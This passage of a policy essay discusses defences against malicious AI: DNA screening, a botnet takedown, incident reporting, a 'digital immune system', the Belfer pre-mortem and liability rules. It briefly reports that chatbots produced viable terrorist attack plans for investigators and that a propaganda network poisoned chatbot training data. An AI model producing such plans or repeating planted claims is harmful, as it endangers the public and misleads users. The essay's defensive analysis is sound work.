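- Remedy accepts that some attacks succeed, and reduces the damage that follows.

### One attack, from start to finish

Suppose a terrorist group adapts an open-weight model to shut down a city's electricity. The power company can make the attack harder to begin by taking its control equipment off the public internet and no longer publishing the names of the engineers who run it. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by using AI to patch its software and requiring a person to confirm any command that would switch off a substation. If the power goes out anyway, hospitals can run on backup generators while engineers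 follow a restart plan they have practised.

Fast repair can prevent much of the damage. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, without any help from AI. Engineers restored it within hours because they could go to the substations and work the switches by hand. A fully automated grid might have stayed off for longer.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) estimates the danger from terrorism by how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed, and how severe the results are. Avoidance, defence and remedy roughly correspond to these three factors, so their effects multiply. The figures below are invented and assume that each successful attack cuts off 100,000 people.

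| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 15 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Hours without power | 48 | 6 |
| Expected person-hours lost a year | 9.6 million | 450,000 |

Together, the measures cut the expected loss by about 95 per cent, although none is close to perfect. The faster restart contributes the most. According to the same paper, AI's help with planning is likely to raise the number of attempts and their success rate more than their severity, because attacks are still hard to carry out. Avoidance and defence would therefore have to improve just to keep the danger at its current level.

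Remedy works well for a power outage because people can restore the electricity. It does much less once a disease has killed people or images of a child's abuse are circulating, so in those cases most of the protection has to come from the earlier stages.

### Screening orders for DNA

An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person still has to obtain the genetic material. Many laboratories buy it from companies that make DNA to order. Those companies are a useful place to block such an attempt because they don't need to know which AI model a customer used, or whether the customer used one.

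The customer sends the company a sequence, the string of letters that describes the DNA. Software compares it with sequences from known dangerous germs and toxins, and a specialist looks at any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. It can then fill the order, ask questions or refuse.

Until recently American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal *Science*, reports that those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary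 to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to make the policy work, will get enough money to do it.

The new U.S. DNA screening policy doesn't bind buyers without federal funding, and a hostile developer is unlikely to have a federal grant. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to cover the rest and says legislation to do so has already been drafted. The policy also leaves out benchtop DNA synthesizers that laboratories already own. Manufacturers may offer to buy them back but don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the policy but thinks its wording could let a determined attacker evade it.

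American rules may still spread screening abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent screen and 90 per cent of those recognise a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop it 72 per cent of the time. But a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could go to one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that keep attackers uncertain about which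 suppliers might let an order through.

Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI companies could detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders. The comparison fits companies that rent out access to their models, but not open-weight models, which users can download once and then run without sending requests to the company.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter dangerous germs without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

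### Seizing servers and removing malware

Police can sometimes stop a system that is already running. On 29 August 2023, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI and its partners had taken over Qakbot, a botnet (a network of hacked computers controlled by one group). Criminals had used it to deliver ransomware and other malware. The FBI found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States.

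With a court's permission, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers. It then used those servers to make the infected computers download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. The owners didn't have to do anything, and many probably never knew their machines were infected. But the file didn't remove any other malware the criminals had installed with Qakbot. Investigators also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

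In December 2023, less than four months later, Microsoft reported new emails spreading Qakbot. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a man in Moscow with leading the group, and said he had kept attacking victims by other methods after the takedown. The operation cleaned up many computers and gave their owners some time, but it did not stop the group.

The same approach could work on malicious AI that depends on a central server, as the strongest systems usually do at present. GLM-5.2 needs eight data-centre chips, so an attacker can't run it on the ordinary office computers in a botnet, and there is a server for police to find. This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve. The model in the PromptLock prototype was already small enough to run on one good computer.

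### Incident reporting

The American state laws that require companies to report AI incidents apply to large frontier developers, and no hostile developer will report itself, so reports of malicious AI have to come from its victims. Some victims are legally required to report. The EU's NIS2 directive, a law on the security of essential services, requires many providers of those services to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

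A delay in warning other targets matters a great deal when the attacker is fast. Suppose a malicious system attacks 30 organisations, three a day. A warning after one day can reach 27 of them before they are attacked, and a warning after three days can reach 21. If the first victim takes a week to notice the break-in, only nine are left to warn.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes rules for deciding which incidents countries should bring to one another's attention, and applies them to ten cases. One is Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, which planted propaganda for AI companies to collect as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33 per cent of the time. The case qualifies for escalation under the rules. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent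 auditors uncovered it, not the AI companies' own monitoring, so a reporting scheme that relied only on developers would have missed it. But the rules exclude a case about military targeting as out of scope, which leaves some of the most dangerous state systems unreported.

Victims also need someone to help them. Nathan Lambert had seen little evidence of serious attacks, but returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of critical software flaws nicknamed "Black October". He cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain, and takes their work as a sign that the system is functioning. That is fair as long as the teams can keep up, but they would already be busy if a second wave of the same size came.

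### A digital immune system

Ali Nouri, a former president of the Federation of American Scientists, argues in *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) that export controls and companies' safeguards can't keep up with a technology that is easy to copy. He proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that each learn what normal activity looks like in one setting, flag anything unusual and act to contain it. Banks already use similar models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

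In a power grid, such a model would monitor a substation for odd voltages or unexpected programs before they damage equipment. In an automated laboratory, it would check each DNA sequence and halt production if it found a toxin gene. On social media, it would look for fake images and coordinated accounts before they spread. Nouri asks the US government to fund the research, test the tools against common standards, and help small utilities, schools and local governments install them.

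The proposal fits the problem well because it needs nothing from the hostile developer. But like a real immune system, it could sometimes attack what it protects. If a grid produces a million readings a day and the model wrongly flags one in 10,000, operators will get 100 false alarms a day. These are a nuisance if the model only sends alerts. However, Nouri's wish for a response "before humans even know" implies that the model could disconnect equipment by itself, in which case a false alarm could cause the blackout the model was meant to prevent. Operators could let it take small, reversible steps alone and leave the large ones to a person.

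The model would also be an attractive target, since it sits deep inside critical equipment and has access to sensitive data. Nouri accepts this and wants the model tested as strictly as any other national security system. Small organisations would find this testing the hardest part to afford.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard on 15 October 2026, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute, and ends with nine predictions that it calls falsifiable.

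Stephen Casper, one of its authors, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data. In an interview for Harvard's news service, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), he counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. These thresholds come from existing laws on frontier AI, so officials would probably collect the figures anyway.

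Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, since companies and government institutes worry most about those dangers. He also expects it to involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. The developer's mistake would be either selling access to a strong model without adequate safeguards or publishing one that nobody can take back.

The first prediction is easy to check and could well turn out wrong, because a bombing planned with a chatbot could easily pass the threshold of 50 casualties without being biological, chemical or cyber. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch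 Up*, these included bombings in American cities. Juelich, another author of the pre-mortem, also interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her the group had begun using AI years ago. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as more exotic ones.

The second prediction is less likely to be wrong, because it covers most of the models a terrorist could obtain. An attack using a model stolen from a well-protected company would refute it, and so might one using a model that a state had trained in secret and passed on. To check the prediction, investigators would have to find out which model the attackers had used, which is hard because a private copy leaves few records.

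Distributors and governments can make mistakes too. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for attacks but left similar ones up. The US government left DNA screening voluntary for years, and its new policy still doesn't cover most private buyers. We can't know whether either decision will contribute to an attack, but both are easier to correct before one happens.

There may be no clear first major event to prepare for. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If that is right, many small attacks could together do great harm without any of them passing Casper's threshold.

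### Should the company behind the model pay?

Suppose someone fine-tunes a free model and uses it to attack a hospital, which loses $10 million. If police never find him, or find him with $3,000 in the bank, the company that published the model may be the only party with the money to pay for the damage.

The hospital would struggle to win under ordinary negligence law. American courts often do not hold a supplier responsible for harm caused by a criminal's deliberate act, unless the supplier should have foreseen the act. The hospital would also have to prove that the company had been careless, using records that only the company holds.

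Lawmakers could change this with a rule of presumptive partial responsibility, which might work as follows:

1. The victim shows that a malicious system did the damage and that a particular company's model contributed substantially to it.
2. The court presumes that the company owes a fixed share of the loss, say 20 per cent. The hostile developer owes the rest.
3. The company can escape by proving that it took certain precautions before release, such as testing for dangerous abilities, filtering the training data or giving defenders early access.

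The hospital would get $2 million, which is much better than nothing, but the stronger argument is about incentives. If a precaution costs a company $30 million and cuts the expected harm to other people from $500 million to $300 million, society gains from it, but a company that owes no damages saves nothing by taking it. A company that owes 20 per cent of the damages expects to save $40 million, which is more than the precaution costs. At 10 per cent it expects to save only $20 million and would rather take the risk.

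The present rules do little to encourage such spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026), a record of its expert panels, found that liability often rewards companies for letting risk build up. The duty to respond to a crisis falls largely on public bodies that are short of money.

Developers of open models have serious objections, since they can't monitor or recall a model after release and earn nothing from most of the people who download it. California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have let the state sue the developer of a very large model over mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, even if someone else had modified the model, unless the modifier had spent more than $10 million on it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers can't predict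 every use of their models, and that the bill would hurt universities and small companies that depend on open ones.

Liability could also harm defenders by persuading companies to stop publishing strong models. Defenders would lose the option that Hugging Face relied on after its break-in, while attackers would keep the copies they already had. Bernardi and colleagues add that open models spread decision-making power and let outsiders examine how the models work.

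Two practical difficulties seem to me at least as serious. A criminal can often choose among several models of similar strength, so a court would find it hard to determine how much any one model added to the damage. And most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a foreign hospital that sued one might never collect. A rule enforceable only against Western publishers could drive them out of the market and leave the supply of free models almost unchanged.

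Courts would also need to know which precautions count. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on a model's tested risks, and a liability rule could use the same tiers. A presumption limited to large companies and the most dangerous tier, with a cap on what those companies owe, would address much of small developers' objection but do nothing about foreign publishers.

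Victims might therefore be better off with a fund that pays them without requiring proof of who was at fault. Terrorism insurance is a precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, so in 2002 Congress agreed to share their largest losses. A levy on AI companies, including foreign ones that sell services in the country, could fund a similar scheme for malicious AI.

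Setting the levy would be difficult because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past ones. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before putting numbers on them. The numbers would be rough, but a rough levy would still pay some victims who now get nothing. A levy would give companies less reason to be careful than liability does, unless companies that took more precautions paid less.

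### Where nobody has to act

Governments have plenty of scenarios for AI disasters, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that nothing turns these into a list of what governments must be able to do. Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic, or slow, risk. The paper finds that this leaves only one active route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis, which is a general review of the country's emergency capabilities.

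The table below shows who can usually act against each type of hostile developer in countries such as the United States and Britain. "Gap" means that either nobody has a legal duty to act or nobody has the power to.

| Hostile developer | Denying what it needs | Stopping the running system | Punishing the builder | Paying the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Gap: no supplier has to check someone with a downloaded model and a home computer | Police, once they find the machine | Police and courts | Gap: the builder can't pay and nobody else has to |
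| Criminal group | Model and cloud companies can refuse service, but few have a duty to check customers | Police, in countries that cooperate. Gap elsewhere | Police and courts, in countries that cooperate. Gap elsewhere | Seized money, if there is any. Otherwise a gap |
| Terrorist group | Intelligence agencies have the duty but may miss a small group. Gap: DNA suppliers need not screen every private buyer | Police or armed forces, if they can locate it | Police and courts, though members may not fear them | Terrorism insurance, for people who have it |
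| State | Export controls on chips. Gap for small systems, which need few | Gap: rival states may have the power, but no duty, and they risk a war | Sanctions and indictments. Gap: no court is likely to try senior officials | Gap: victims can rarely make a foreign state pay |
| Insider at a legitimate company | The employer, which controls access | The employer, if it hosts the system. Gap for a stolen copy | Police and courts | The employer, if a court finds it was careless |
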